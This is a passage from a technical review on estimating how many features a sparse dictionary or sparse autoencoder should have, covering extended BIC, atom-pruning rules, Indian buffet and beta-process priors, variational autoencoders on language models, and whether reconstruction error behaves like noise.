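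The margins in these decisions were wide. At 10 dB, the signal has ten times the energy of the noise, and each atom contributes 1/128 of that energy. Leaving out one atom can therefore raise the squared residual by up to 10/128, or 7.8%, which adds about 19,000 to the misfit. At k = 4, the penalty for the atom is about 1,040. The rules would still keep the real atoms if the penalty were several times larger, so we can learn little from these tests about whether the correct factor is ln(nd), ln n or ln(np).

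The results were less reliable with 256 atoms. These are the average sizes that the extended BIC selected:

| Signal-to-noise ratio | k = 4 | k = 6 | k = 8 | k = 10 | k = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 dB | 258.5 | 256.3 | 253.4 | 246.3 | 308.1 |
| 20 dB | 259.3 | 256.8 | 256.4 | 256.4 | 256.0 |
| 30 dB | 258.8 | 261.0 | 258.1 | 261.9 | 263.7 |
| 40 dB | 265.1 | 260.1 | 260.8 | 275.6 | 268.3 |

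In the hardest case, with k = 12 and the most noise, individual runs ended with 225 to 386 atoms. A second criterion in the study, based on a more refined form of description length, gave an average of 444 in the same case. The overestimates at 40 dB probably come from imperfect training. When there is little noise, a slightly inaccurate atom leaves an error well above the noise, and adding another atom can reduce that error enough to outweigh the penalty for a larger dictionary. At 40 dB, the learned dictionaries had errors on new signals 6% to 29% higher than the true dictionary's.

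Training also matters at the correct size. With 128 atoms, k = 4 and 40 dB, the adaptive algorithm's error on new signals was about 15% of the error from the same K-SVD method with the size fixed at the true N. Dumitrescu and Giurcăneanu suspect that the fixed-size version gets stuck in poor solutions. If so, when one dictionary is trained per width, differences in their criteria could partly reflect how well each training run went. The adaptive algorithm reduces this problem by comparing subsets of one dictionary.

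When k was unknown, they ran the algorithm for several values and kept the combination with the lowest criterion value. At 10 dB, the extended BIC chose k = 5 when the true value was 8, and k = 8 when it was 12, but the average estimated dictionary size stayed within one atom of the true 128. The estimates of k may be low because the penalty per latent value is too large. Only the d coordinates of one signal provide information about each latent value, which would justify a penalty of about ln 64 = 4.2 instead of ln(nd) = 12.5. Weak values lost in the noise could also lower the estimates.

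The study doesn't report results for AIC. Dumitrescu and Giurcăneanu tried an older criterion by Akaike and one by Hannan and Quinn, but dropped both after preliminary tests that they say may have been insufficient.

*Model-based Sparse Coding beyond Gaussian Independent Model* (Xing, Xie and Zhong, 2021) uses BIC to choose k, with the number of atoms, N, fixed in advance. The BIC penalty is ln(nd) times the number of parameters, which comprise the decoder entries, the values of the active latents and two more per signal. The algorithm starts at k = 1 and increases k until BIC rises. The simulation with Gaussian noise used an undercomplete dictionary of 30 atoms in 100 dimensions. It measured how close the span of the learned atoms was to the true span, rather than whether BIC found the right k. Because N was fixed, the experiment provides no evidence about choosing it.

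### Finding the size without a criterion

A good estimate of N doesn't require an information criterion. Pali and Schnass (2018), in *Dictionary learning*, adjust the size with rules about individual atoms. Their algorithm merges any two atoms whose inner product is above 0.7. It deletes an atom that has too few reliable observations, meaning inputs on which the atom's value is clearly larger than noise would produce. It also looks for directions that recur in the residuals and adds them as atoms.

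They tested it on a true dictionary of 192 random atoms in 128 dimensions. Each round used 120,000 new signals, 5% of which were pure noise. The initial dictionary had 128, 192 or 512 atoms. When signals contained six atoms on average, the algorithm recovered all 192 atoms from every starting size. It ended with surplus atoms only at the lowest deletion threshold, d = 128 reliable observations.

With ten atoms per signal on average, the threshold mattered much more. The thresholds were 128, 621 (d ln d) and 1,242 observations. At the lowest, the algorithm never found the full dictionary. When it started from 512 atoms, it ended with about 1.5 times the true number, and only about half of the true atoms had a match with an inner product of at least 0.99. Most of the others had a match above 0.98, so the directions were nearly right even though the dictionary was too large.

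The threshold has much the same effect as the penalty for a rare latent. If an atom's squared value is c·s2 when it is active, it lowers the misfit by about c for each of those inputs. The total reduction exceeds the penalty for the atom's direction once the atom has been active on more than (d/c) ln(np) inputs. In both approaches, the number of observations needed for an atom is proportional to the dimension times a logarithm.

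Dumitrescu and Giurcăneanu also ran this method on their own simulated data. With 4,000 signals, it gave very poor results. With 20,000, its average estimates of the dictionary size were between 123 and 129 for a true size of 128, but it estimated k as 3 or 4 even when the true value was 12.

### Tests made for interpretability

Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge, who wanted to apply sparse autoencoders to language models, ran simulations for Conjecture's interim report *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders* (2022). Their noiseless data had 512 features, each a random direction in 256 dimensions, with about five active on each input. Some features were more frequent than others, and some tended to occur together.

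The report measures recovery by the mean max cosine similarity, which is the highest cosine similarity between each true feature and any decoder direction, averaged over the true features. A value of 1 means that the dictionary contains every true feature. The measure does not penalize surplus latents. Dictionaries between one and eight times the true size all scored almost perfectly, so finding the directions was evidently much easier than determining the number of features.

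When the true features are unknown, the report proposes comparing each dictionary with larger ones by the same measure. Two dictionaries that both contain all the true features should agree closely, while surplus latents differ between training runs. In the simulation, the similarity was highest when the smaller dictionary had about the right size. However, Conjecture notes that a dictionary that is too small may learn either mixtures of features or only the most common ones. In the second case, it would also agree well with every larger dictionary, so the similarity would not show that features were missing.

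Dead latents were a second indicator, since almost none appeared until the dictionary exceeded the true size. This probably depends on the lack of noise. Pali and Schnass point out that in noisy data even a random atom will sometimes be selected by mistake, so an unnecessary latent may not die.

Neither indicator gave a clear answer on a small language model with 256-dimensional activations. Even the largest dictionaries had no dead latents, and dictionaries of different sizes often contained quite different directions. The report offered "very weak, tentative evidence" of more than 100,000 features. In a later comment, one author regretted giving a number and strongly suspected that the autoencoders had not trained for long enough. The author added that the loss had mistakenly divided the L1 penalty by the number of latents, which made it harder to find good settings across widths. In the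 follow-up slides *Minor sparse coding update*, Sharkey, Braun and Millidge made the simulation harder by using eight times as many features as dimensions and feature frequencies that follow a power law.

In a May 2023 note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, Trenton Bricken and colleagues came closer to a model-order criterion by proposing to define features as the simplest factorisation of the activations. They measured simplicity by a form of description length, the information needed to write down both the dictionary and the latent values. To estimate this length, they sorted the entries of each matrix into a histogram with 100 bins and added up −ln of each entry's frequency.

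They projected sparse vectors at random into 32 dimensions, trained dictionaries of different sizes with different L1 penalties, and plotted reconstruction error against total information. The solutions "bounced" when the dictionary size matched the true number of factors. No other size gave a better combination of low error and low information, and the mean max cosine similarity was also best there. This is probably because, up to the true size, additional columns make the latent values sparser, so recording them takes less information. Beyond the true size, additional columns increase the information needed for the dictionary but save little elsewhere. The note describes the experiments as preliminary and says that a bounce in real data would be significant evidence that there are "real features" to find.

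In a simulation of gene expression, the number of latents was a poor guide to the number of true variables. Schuster (2024), in *Can sparse autoencoders make sense of gene expression latent variable models?*, generated five observed counts from three hidden variables, compressed them with an ordinary autoencoder, and trained sparse autoencoders of many widths on the compressed data. Schuster then counted the latents that correlated with a given variable at 0.95 or above. In TopK autoencoders, this number rose roughly exponentially with width for every setting of k. Autoencoders with an L1 penalty did not show this pattern, and how quickly duplicate latents increased with width depended largely on the strength of the penalty. The best of these autoencoders had one to five latents per variable.

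Part of the growth in TopK autoencoders may come from setting k as a percentage of the width, which made wider autoencoders keep more latents active even though the data still had three hidden variables. Those variables were also not sparse, since two had probabilities of 0.5 and 0.9, and they fitted into the four-dimensional representation without superposition.

In Schuster's larger simulation, the true number of features depends on whether one wants to count gene programs or genes. The simulation had 100 gene programs, 40 cell types, three sources of technical variation and 20,000 observed genes. One sparse autoencoder had 11,849 active latents. Individual latents matched many of the genes, and also the programs as modified by cell type, but not the original 100 program variables.

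### What the successful tests have in common

In every dictionary test where a method found the right size, the data were built from a finite list of fixed directions, with a few active on each input and either no added noise or mostly Gaussian noise. Under those conditions, the extended BIC can count the directions well if training also finds them. Because the simulations assume such a list, they do not test whether activation vectors are built from one.

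The directions were also easy to tell apart. Random directions in many dimensions are nearly perpendicular, and the largest inner product between two atoms in Pali and Schnass's data was 0.32. Features with related meanings could be much closer together. Pali and Schnass's merging rule would combine two true atoms with an inner product of 0.75 into one.

The atoms in Dumitrescu and Giurcăneanu's data were also about equally common, each appearing in between 1.6% and 9.4% of the signals, so the experiments didn't cover the range where the penalty for rare latents matters. Frequencies vary much more in real data. When Pali and Schnass applied their algorithm to small patches of a photograph, the ten most common atoms were over ten times as likely to be used as the ten rarest. Doubling the required number of observations cut the dictionary from about 106 atoms to 54, with little effect on the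 reconstruction error. There was no clear boundary between atoms that belonged in the dictionary and atoms that didn't.

Each simulated feature also had exactly the same direction on every input. Conjecture lists variation in direction as one possible reason its language model behaved differently from its simulation. In the three-ray example, such variation can mislead a criterion that includes the naming cost. Suppose the features' directions vary a little, so that the points scatter across each ray with variance v·s2, while the criterion assumes a noise variance of s2. Splitting one ray then lowers the misfit by 0.21vn and raises the naming cost by 0.575n. Once v exceeds about 2.7, the criterion accepts a fourth latent for large n, although there are only three features. Collecting more data does not correct the mistake, because both quantities grow in proportion to n.

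## Can a Bayesian prior infer the number of features without comparing sizes?

The criteria above require training dictionaries of several widths or pruning one dictionary step by step. The alternative is to fit a single dictionary with more columns than necessary, under a prior that allows some columns to go unused. The posterior then gives a probability for each number of columns in use, as the MAP order rule requires.

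### Automatic relevance determination

The simplest such prior gives every column its own variance. Cheng, Yin and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Bayesian Learning for Data Analysis*, describe the general approach of starting with too many parameters, then choosing the prior's settings to maximise the evidence. If the best variance for a column is zero, the column is switched off. This is called automatic relevance determination (ARD).

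In the free-mean example, ARD gives the mean a normal prior with variance v and chooses v to maximize the evidence. The sample average x̄ then has variance v + 1/n, so the evidence is highest at v = x̄² − 1/n, or at zero if that is negative. ARD therefore removes the mean when n x̄² is below 1. If the true mean is 0, ARD keeps the superfluous parameter in 32% of data sets, twice as often as AIC does. When the d entries of a column share one variance and d is large, ARD keeps a superfluous column nearly half the time. The exact rates differ in a dictionary, where the latent values are also unknown. The superfluous variances that remain are tiny and do little harm to predictions, but counting features requires a threshold below which a variance is treated as zero.

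Variational autoencoders prune latents in a similar way. Their encoder outputs a distribution for each latent instead of a single value, and training penalizes any departure from a fixed prior. *Sparsity in Variational Autoencoders* (2018) describes a model of handwritten digits that had 16 latents and used only eight. Setting the other eight to zero left the generated digits unchanged.

### The Indian buffet process

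ARD still needs a maximum width. The Indian buffet process removes that limit. It is a prior on binary matrices with one row per input and infinitely many columns, one per feature. An entry is 1 if the feature is active on that input.

We can start with N features. Feature j has its own firing probability, drawn from a Beta(α/N, 1) distribution, whose mean is α/(N + α). The expected number of active features per input is then Nα/(N + α), which approaches α as N grows. Letting N go to infinity and averaging over the firing probabilities leaves a simple procedure for generating the matrix:

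1. The first input activates a Poisson-distributed number of features with mean α.
2. Input i activates each feature already in use with probability m/i, where m is the number of earlier inputs that used it.
3. Input i then adds a Poisson-distributed number of new features with mean α/i.

In the story behind the name, the inputs are customers at an endless buffet who favour popular dishes. With α = 10, the first customer takes about ten dishes. The second takes about five of those and five new ones. The order of the inputs has no effect on the probability of the matrix, and the expected total after n inputs is

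α(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n) ≈ α(ln n + 0.577)

Each feature that m inputs use multiplies the matrix's prior probability by α/(m·C(n, m)). On the scale of the misfit, this factor is a penalty of 2 ln C(n, m) + 2 ln(m/α). The first term is the penalty for specifying which inputs the feature fires on, so this prior already includes the kind of naming penalty that protected the extended BIC against feature splitting.

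### What the prior assumes about growth

With α = 10, the expected total is 144 features after a million inputs and 213 after a billion. A thousandfold increase in data adds 10 ln 1,000, or about 69 features. The added features are rare, because under the prior the expected number of features used by exactly m inputs is α/m. This gives about 23 features for every tenfold range of frequency, and a sample a thousand times larger covers three more such ranges, all at lower frequencies.

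*Sparse Infinite Random Feature Latent Variable Modeling* (Zhang, 2022) assumes that the number of latent dimensions grows to infinity with the number of observations. In x = Df + e, however, the number of features N is fixed. The posterior gives the number of features that these n inputs used, and the forecast of how many more would appear comes from the prior.

The parameter α also sets both L0 and the total number of latents that fire, and sparse autoencoders don't fit the relation this implies between the two. The widest one trained on Claude 3 Sonnet had fewer than 300 active latents per token, yet about 11.7 million latents fired in a sample of 10 million tokens. With α = 300, the expected total for that sample is about 5,000.

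More flexible priors can separate the number of active features per input from the total number of features. The beta process, the general form behind the Indian buffet process, has a second parameter c. *Bayesian Nonparametric Dictionary Learning for Compressed Sensing MRI* (2013) gives the growth of the total over n inputs as cγ ln n, where γ is the expected number of active features per input. Other generalisations change how much the inputs share. In *An Infinite BART model* (2025), two extra parameters control whether the columns of the matrix resemble each other or have their ones in different rows. In power-law versions, the number of new features at input i falls as i^(σ−1) instead of 1/i, with σ between 0 and 1, so the total grows as n^σ.

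Suppose, purely for illustration, that every live latent is a feature. We can then choose c or σ to match the 11.7 million and see what each prior implies for a larger sample:

| Prior, with 300 active features per input | 10 million tokens | 1 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Indian buffet process | 5,000 | 6,400 |
| Beta process, c = 5,150 | 11.7 million | 18.8 million |
| Power law, σ = 0.62 | 11.8 million | 205 million |

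The last two priors agree on the current sample but differ more than tenfold on the next one. Fitting them to subsamples of different sizes could show which describes the growth better. An auditor's estimate of how many features are still missing would depend heavily on the choice of prior.

### Genes and image patches

*Nonparametric Bayesian Sparse Factor Models with Application to Gene Expression Modeling* (Knowles and Ghahramani, 2011) used the Indian buffet process to infer the number of hidden factors that regulate genes. Each factor in the model affects only some genes, so the rows of the binary matrix are genes instead of inputs, and the sparsity is in D instead of f.

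They tested it on data simulated from a known wiring diagram of the bacterium *E. coli*, with 16 factors and 100 genes. Each of the ten data sets had 100 samples and a signal-to-noise ratio of 10. With α fixed at 1, the posterior number of factors averaged 16.1, with a standard deviation of 1.46. The prior expectation for 100 genes is only 5.2, so the data outweighed the prior. When the model also inferred α, the average rose to 18.3. With 16 factors in use and a weak prior on α, the estimate of α is about 16/5.2, or roughly 3, which triples the odds of each further factor compared with α = 1.

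Ordinary factor analysis with 20 factors used the four spare ones to fit noise, and ARD prevented this. On a real data set of 12,557 genes from 171 prostate cancer patients, the nonparametric model found a median of 12 factors. All these data sets had far fewer factors than dimensions, so none of the results test superposition.

Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2009), in *Non-Parametric Bayesian Dictionary Learning for Sparse Image Representations*, applied the beta process to image patches. Each patch uses a few atoms, just as each input to a sparse autoencoder uses a few features. Their method infers the number of atoms, and it doesn't need to know the noise variance or the sparsity level in advance to remove noise or fill in missing pixels. *Sparse Bayesian Dictionary Learning with a Gaussian Hierarchical Model* (2015) describes this as an important advantage over K-SVD and similar methods,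 which need one or the other. But natural images have no known dictionary size, so good restoration doesn't confirm that the inferred number of atoms is correct.

This approach may produce duplicate features. *Bayesian Nonparametric Factor Analysis via Marginalized Dirichlet Process Column Clustering* (2026) points out that the beta process has no mechanism for identifying two nearly collinear columns as redundant. The prior still gives some indirect protection, because splitting a feature that m inputs use into two that m/2 inputs use each lowers the prior probability by a factor of roughly 2^m. This penalty is enough to prevent exact duplicates, since the second column doesn't improve the fit. As with the extended BIC, though, it may not prevent splitting when a feature's direction varies between inputs.

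### Penalising any use of an atom

A simpler approach keeps an ordinary training objective and adds a charge for each atom that is used at all. Zhao, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Probabilistic Framework for Dictionary Learning with Parsimonious Activation*, minimise

‖X − DF‖² + λ₁ Σ f_ji + λ₂ Σ_j max_i f_ji

where X holds the data and f_ji, between 0 and 1, is the value of atom j on input i. The second term is the usual L1 penalty. The third charges each atom once, for its largest value on any input, which pushes whole atoms out of use.

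Both penalties come from a prior. If the values follow a Beta(1, β) distribution, then λ₁ is approximately β − 1. Each atom also has an on/off label that switches when the atom's largest value passes a threshold δ. This label gives the third term, with λ₂ = 1.

The experiments used grayscale patches of 8 × 8 pixels from two collections of small images, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, and a dictionary of 128 atoms. The 2025 paper reports that fewer than one-tenth of the atoms were used. Zhao, Tang and Li (2026), in *On the Sparsity-Storage-Accuracy Tradeoff in Parsimoniously Activated Dictionary Learning*, give these results for CIFAR-100 with 2,000 training patches:

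| Method | Atoms used | Reconstruction error (RMSE) |
|---|---|---|
| Parsimonious activation | 19 | 0.099 |
| K-SVD | 20 | 0.152 |
| Sparse autoencoder with learned thresholds (JumpReLU) | 61 | 0.104 |

This is good compression, which is the stated aim of the 2026 paper, but it is weaker as a way to count features. A patch has 64 dimensions, so 19 atoms are too few to span the space, and superposition would require more than 64.

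The penalty also doesn't follow strictly from the prior. The 2025 derivation sets the noise variance to 1 by normalising the data, but normalising fixes the variance of the data and leaves the noise variance unknown. A sharp threshold in the prior would give zero probability to values above δ, whereas the penalty grows steadily with the largest value. The 2026 paper calls the penalty a convex surrogate.

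More importantly, the charge for using an atom is at most λ₂ = 1, however many inputs there are. The total squared error grows with n, so the charge matters less and less as data accumulate. The prior itself has a similar problem. The 2026 paper derives the expected number of atoms above the threshold as

N[1 − (1 − (1 − δ)^β)^n]

For any fixed δ below 1, this tends to N as n grows. With β = 2.31, which corresponds to the paper's estimate of λ₁, a threshold of 0.983 gives 19 of the 128 atoms for 2,000 patches and 103 for 20,000. The fitted dictionary may not follow this formula, but the prior gives no reason to expect a stable count.

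### Can we trust the posterior count?

The Indian buffet process can overcount features even when the likelihood is correct. Suppose the data follow x = Df + e and the model has already found all N features. For each input, the prior odds that it also uses one extra feature, shared with no other input, are α/n. Bayes' rule multiplies these odds by a likelihood ratio that averages exactly 1 when the extra feature is absent. The posterior odds summed over all n inputs therefore average α, however large n is. If one input isn't enough to tell whether a weak feature is present, the posterior will contain about α surplus features that fire once each.

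Ignoring features that fire on only one input would remove this error, but it would also remove any real features that rare. Knowles and Ghahramani saw surplus features in a version of their simulation where every connection had the same strength. The sampler always found at least 16 factors but sometimes added others that fitted noise.

The choice of α matters less for features that fire more often. For the latent that fires on 1,000 of a billion inputs, recording the firings adds about 29,600 on the scale of the misfit, while raising α from 10 to 100 changes the penalty by only 4.6. The choice of α affects borderline cases and, as in the gene simulation, small data sets.

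The noise assumptions can matter far more. If the model learns the noise variance, the exact prior on that variance has almost no effect, because it has only as much influence as a few extra residuals added to the existing nd. Fixing the variance at the wrong value distorts the inferred number of features, just as it does under BIC. The assumed form of the noise also matters. Knowles and Ghahramani found a single variance for all genes too restrictive and gave each gene its own.

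Computation is the harder obstacle. Knowles and Ghahramani's sampler revisits every entry of the binary matrix in each sweep, which takes computation proportional to n × d × N. For the prostate data this product is about 26 million, and 1,000 sweeps took just under eight hours. With a billion activation vectors of dimension 4,096 and a million latents, the product would be about 160 billion times larger. The sampler also needs many sweeps. When it drew new factors from the prior, it took around 5,000 iterations to reach a sensible number of factors, and a better proposal cut this to about 1,500. Knowles and Ghahramani describe the method as feasible for large data sets as long as the number of factors stays relatively small.

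### Bayesian autoencoders on language models

Variational methods replace sampling with optimisation, and several groups have trained variational sparse autoencoders on language-model activations. These models infer useful quantities, but they do not infer the number of features, N.

Baker and Li (2025), in *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders*, gave a TopK autoencoder a Gaussian distribution for each latent. They fixed the width at 2,048 and k at 256, and trained on a one-layer language model. When the latents' variances are held constant, the method reduces to TopK with a penalty on squared latent values. This penalty works against counting features because it favors duplicates. One latent with value c adds c² to the penalty, while two identical latents with value c/2 add only c²/2 together. When the model learned the variances and sampled from the distributions, the noise changed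 which latents were selected. The explained variance fell from 90% to 75% at the lowest noise setting in their main comparison and to 25% at the highest. They suggest a prior with a point mass at zero as an alternative. The Indian buffet process supplies such a prior.

*Sparse Autoencoders, Again?* (Lu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) avoids part of this problem by multiplying each latent by one minus its standard deviation. An unused latent reverts to the prior, whose standard deviation is 1, so the decoder receives zero instead of noise. On about 2.1 million activation vectors from a Pythia language model, the method used an average of 22.5 latents per input, compared with 87.9 for an ordinary variational autoencoder, and had the lowest error of the methods compared.

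The new method estimates k. In a simulation with three separate four-dimensional subspaces, it found 5, 4 and 4 active dimensions for inputs from the three subspaces. The ordinary variational autoencoder found 13 for each, close to the total of 12. But in the linear case that total is a rank, which can't exceed d and so can't be used to count features in superposition.

In *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow*, Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026) come closest to inferring the number of features. Their model treats each latent as on or off, and learns a firing probability for each latent and a noise variance for each coordinate. They trained it on activations from the language model Gemma-2-2B with up to 524,288 latents, which shows that probabilistic inference can run at that scale. As the width grew from 16,384 to 524,288 latents, the accuracy of detecting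 a concept from a single latent rose from 77.1% to 78.9%, and the gains did not clearly stop at any width.

They chose each width in advance, and the model has no prior that pulls firing probabilities towards zero. Adding the Beta(α/N, 1) prior would bring it closer to a beta process, but on/off latents would still inflate the count, since a feature that appears at several strengths may need several columns. The model also treats tokens as independent draws. *Priors in Time* (2025) finds the same assumption in standard sparse autoencoders and argues that it can make them miss the temporal structure of language. The Indian buffet process shares this problem because it ignores the order of the inputs, so a feature that stays active through a long passage counts as many separate pieces of evidence.

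The training objective of Vafaii and colleagues, in its standard form, is an upper bound on the negative log-likelihood with the latents averaged out. One could compare this bound across widths, but that would bring back the comparison of sizes. The comparison would also need a penalty for the decoder, because training fits the decoder instead of integrating it out, and the gap between the bound and the true value could change with the width.

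## Is the reconstruction error of a sparse autoencoder noise?

The rules described so far measure improvements in fit in units of the noise variance, s2. In many sciences, this noise has a physical source. For example, two readings of the same voltage differ slightly. But a language model that processes the same text twice produces the same activation vector, apart from rounding, so the term e in x = Df + e is the part of x that the dictionary does not model.

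Being deterministic doesn't rule out treating e as noise. A pseudo-random number generator is deterministic, but its output works as noise because no simple model can predict it. Under the Gaussian model, e should also have no pattern. Its variance should be the same in every direction and on every input, and its value on one token should not help predict its value on the next.

### How the assumed variance decides the width

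Suppose we have 10,000 activation vectors of dimension 100, scaled so that each coordinate has variance 1, and autoencoders of four widths with k = 10. We fix s2 in advance and apply the extended BIC. A wider dictionary scores better if the drop in squared residual, divided by s2, exceeds the rise in the penalty.

| Width N | Mean squared residual | Drop in total squared residual | Rise in penalty | Wins if s2 is below |
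|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.40 | | | |
| 400 | 0.34 | 60,000 | 414,000 | 0.145 |
| 800 | 0.30 | 40,000 | 687,000 | 0.058 |
| 1,600 | 0.28 | 20,000 | 1,233,000 | 0.016 |

On the same data with the same penalty, the criterion selects 200 latents when the noise variance s2 is set to 0.2 and 1,600 when it is set to 0.01. The only real noise is rounding error, which in a common 16-bit number format is at most 0.4% of a value, so its variance is a few millionths of the squared value. With s2 that small, the criterion would select the widest dictionary available.

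The usual solution is to estimate s2 from the residual, which gives the misfit nd ln s2(N). In this example, the criterion then selects 200 latents because going to 400 lowers the misfit by only 163,000. But estimating s2 separately for each dictionary treats everything that dictionary fails to reconstruct as noise, including features that a wider dictionary would capture.

When there are fewer components than dimensions, some directions contain only noise, so the smallest eigenvalues of the covariance matrix should all be about equal to the noise variance. Li, Adalı and Calhoun use this as a check on brain scans in *Sample Dependence Correction for Order Selection in fMRI Analysis*. Even in this setting, a mistake in the noise level can carry over to the number of components, and vice versa, because the two are estimated together, as Beckmann and Smith do in *Probabilistic Independent Component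 Analysis for Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging*. A dictionary with more columns than dimensions normally leaves no noise-only directions.

### What the residual contains

Interpretability researchers call the residual, the part of the activations that the autoencoder leaves unexplained, "dark matter". In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) examined it in 329 public autoencoders for the language models Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. They used linear regression to predict the residual from the activation vector, fitting on 150,000 vectors and testing on 97,000 others. The regression explained between 15% and 72% of the variance of the residual vector, with lower values for autoencoders with more features. A separate regression explained between 70% and 95% of the variance in the residual's squared length.

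The figures for the vector are averages over coordinates. Shi and colleagues point out that such an average isn't the share of the total squared error, because it gives every coordinate equal weight regardless of its variance.

Predicting the error vector from x is also weaker evidence against noise than it seems, because x would contain any true noise and so partly predict it. If the noise has variance s² and the features contribute variance λ in a given direction, linear regression on x recovers a share s²/(λ + s²) of the noise variance in that direction. Where the features hardly vary, x is almost entirely noise and the prediction is nearly perfect. An R² of 0.5 is therefore compatible with independent Gaussian noise.

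A linear function of x can partly predict the squared length of the error. This would be impossible if the dictionary had recovered the features correctly and left only Gaussian noise of constant variance. In 4,000 dimensions, the squared length of such noise would also vary little, with a standard deviation of only about 2% of its mean. The actual error is much larger on some inputs than on others. Engels and colleagues compared autoencoders with 16,000 to a million latents and found that the small and large ones reconstructed largely the same tokens badly.

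One explanation for the residual's predictable length is that the dictionary lacks some features. Suppose the missing features have perpendicular directions and each has the value 1 when active. The squared length of the residual then equals the number of missing features active on that input. Adding up the projections of x onto the missing features' directions gives the same number, so the squared length is a linear function of x.

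Their model splits the residual into three parts: features absent from the dictionary, a dense component that no small set of directions can represent, and error that the autoencoder itself introduces, for instance by giving a latent the wrong value. To estimate the sizes, they tracked how much variance remained unexplained as the width grew, with and without the linear prediction added to the reconstruction. For one layer of Gemma 2 9B, with about 60 active latents per token, their fitted curves imply the following shares of the activation variance:

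| Part of the residual | N = 16,384 | N = 1,048,576 |
|---|---|---|
| Absent features | 12.5% | 3.3% |
| Other linearly predictable error | 6.4% | 6.4% |
| Error that is not linearly predictable | 12.2% | 12.2% |
| Total | 31.1% | 21.9% |

Engels and colleagues suggest that the second row is mainly the dense component and the third is mainly introduced error. They tested this on artificial data, using an autoencoder's reconstructions as activations and adding known amounts of noise. Their estimate of the dense component had a correlation of 0.98 with the noise added to the activations, and their estimate of introduced error had a correlation of 0.90 with the noise added to the output. The method did not work as expected on artificial data built from random directions, so the split depends on the true features having a geometry like that of learned latents.

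If the split is roughly right, only the dense component could be the kind of noise the criteria require, and even that may contain structure such as nonlinear features. A model-order rule is supposed to count the absent features. Estimating the noise variance s2 from the whole residual would then make it three to five times too large, enough to change the selected width in the example above.

The part of the error that a linear regression can't predict is harder to interpret. New autoencoders trained on this part left 59% of its variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the linearly predictable part, and their latents were somewhat less interpretable. This suggests the unpredictable part contains fewer missing features, but the difference is small. A stronger encoder, which searches for the best latents for each input, cut the total unexplained variance by 3–5% but left the unpredictable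 part almost unchanged. So choosing the wrong latents from a good dictionary can't explain most of this part, unless the stronger encoder makes similar mistakes.

Even if the residual looked Gaussian, it could still consist of many weak features that the autoencoder missed. Deng, Tao and Benton (2023) note in *Measuring Feature Sparsity in Language Models* that data made from sparse features start to look approximately Gaussian when there are far more features than dimensions.

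The composition of the error also depends on the training data. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) trained autoencoders on medical text only and compared them with the general-purpose Gemma Scope autoencoders at the same layer of Gemma 2 9B. The specialised ones left a smaller residual, and a linear regression could predict less of it. This fits the idea that much of the predictable error consists of features the general dictionaries were too small to include. s2 therefore depends partly on the training set.

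In their September 2026 survey, Shi and colleagues still cite the fit by Engels and colleagues as the refereed estimate of dark matter, and they warn against combining it with other figures that go by the same name. One of those figures, about 39%, is the share of weighted influence that passed through reconstruction error in a study that traced influence through an 18-layer model. It describes the model's computation and can't be converted into a share of variance.

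### Errors of the same size do different amounts of harm

If the reconstruction error were irrelevant noise, replacing activations with their reconstructions should disturb a model no more than random errors of the same length. Wes Gurnee found that it disturbs GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, much more. Lee and Heimersheim (2024) confirmed this in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, where they repeated the comparison on about two million tokens and measured the change in the model's next-token probabilities.

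Gurnee had drawn the random errors with equal probability in all directions, but activations vary much more in some directions than in others. Lee and Heimersheim instead made each random error the difference between two random vectors with the same covariance as real activations. Errors in these directions changed the predictions about as much as reconstruction errors did, although the match varied considerably between layers. Reconstruction errors probably just lie in directions where activations vary a lot and where the model is therefore more sensitive, so they may not be unusually harmful.

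This correction doesn't fix the noise model, which assumes the same variance in every direction. Replacing s2 with a full covariance matrix would let the noise variance differ by direction. But the likelihood would then divide errors by the variance in their direction, giving the least weight to errors in high-variance directions. If the model is most sensitive in those directions, these are the errors that matter most.

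The error does limited harm. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) found that the model responds to reconstructions mostly as it does to its own activations, with a small systematic shift. Engels and colleagues restored the linearly predictable part of the residual and the rest separately, and found that each improved the predictions roughly in proportion to its size, so neither part is obviously safe to discard.

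### Tokens are not independent samples

The likelihood treats n activation vectors as n independent draws. But tokens in one document share a language and usually a topic, and each activation vector can depend on all the text before it. Researchers commonly shuffle the vectors before training, but this adds no information.

The free-mean example shows how much this can matter. Suppose neighbouring measurements have correlation ρ, and the correlation falls by a factor of ρ with each further step. The sample average is then only as precise as the average of

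n_eff = n(1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ)

independent measurements. This is the effective sample size. With ρ = 0.9 it is n/19, so an unnecessary free mean lowers the misfit by 19 on average instead of 1. With a million measurements, the unnecessary parameter passes BIC's penalty in 39% of data sets, compared with 0.02% if the measurements are independent.

Brain imaging has a well-studied version of this problem. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) records activity at thousands of points called voxels, and researchers estimate how many separate sources produced the signals. Neighbouring voxels have similar values because the scanner blurs the image and researchers often smooth it further to reduce noise. Li and colleagues simulated scans with eight sources and applied AIC, BIC and a related criterion. All three found the right number in the unsmoothed data but substantially overestimated it after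 smoothing, although the sources were the same.

To correct this, they kept every second voxel, then every third, and so on, until the remaining values were as unpredictable as independent Gaussian values. They measured unpredictability by the entropy rate, which for a Gaussian sequence of variance 1 reaches its maximum, ln √(2πe), only when the values are independent. They then used the number of remaining voxels as the sample size in the likelihood. After this correction, the criteria were right in most of the smoothed simulations. In real scans of 12 people, smoothing had raised the estimates, which makes little sense because smoothing removes information. After the correction, smoothing lowered them slightly.

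For language models, the adjustment could be much larger. Engels and colleagues used about 247,000 tokens from 300 passages. If the passages are independent, the effective sample size is between 300 and 247,000. Using 300 would cut BIC's penalty per parameter from 12.4 to 5.7, but it would divide the improvement in fit by more than 800. Treating the tokens as independent therefore distorts BIC much more by inflating the likelihood than by increasing the penalty.

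The thinning method doesn't transfer directly, because it assumes that correlation disappears beyond a fixed distance, whereas a topic can last for a whole document. Thinning would also remove rare latents, since a latent that fires on 1,000 of a billion tokens would fire about once in a sample of a million. It seems better to train on all tokens and use the effective sample size only in the criterion. That size also differs between latents. If the 1,000 firings come from 20 documents, they may carry little more information than 20 independent observations.

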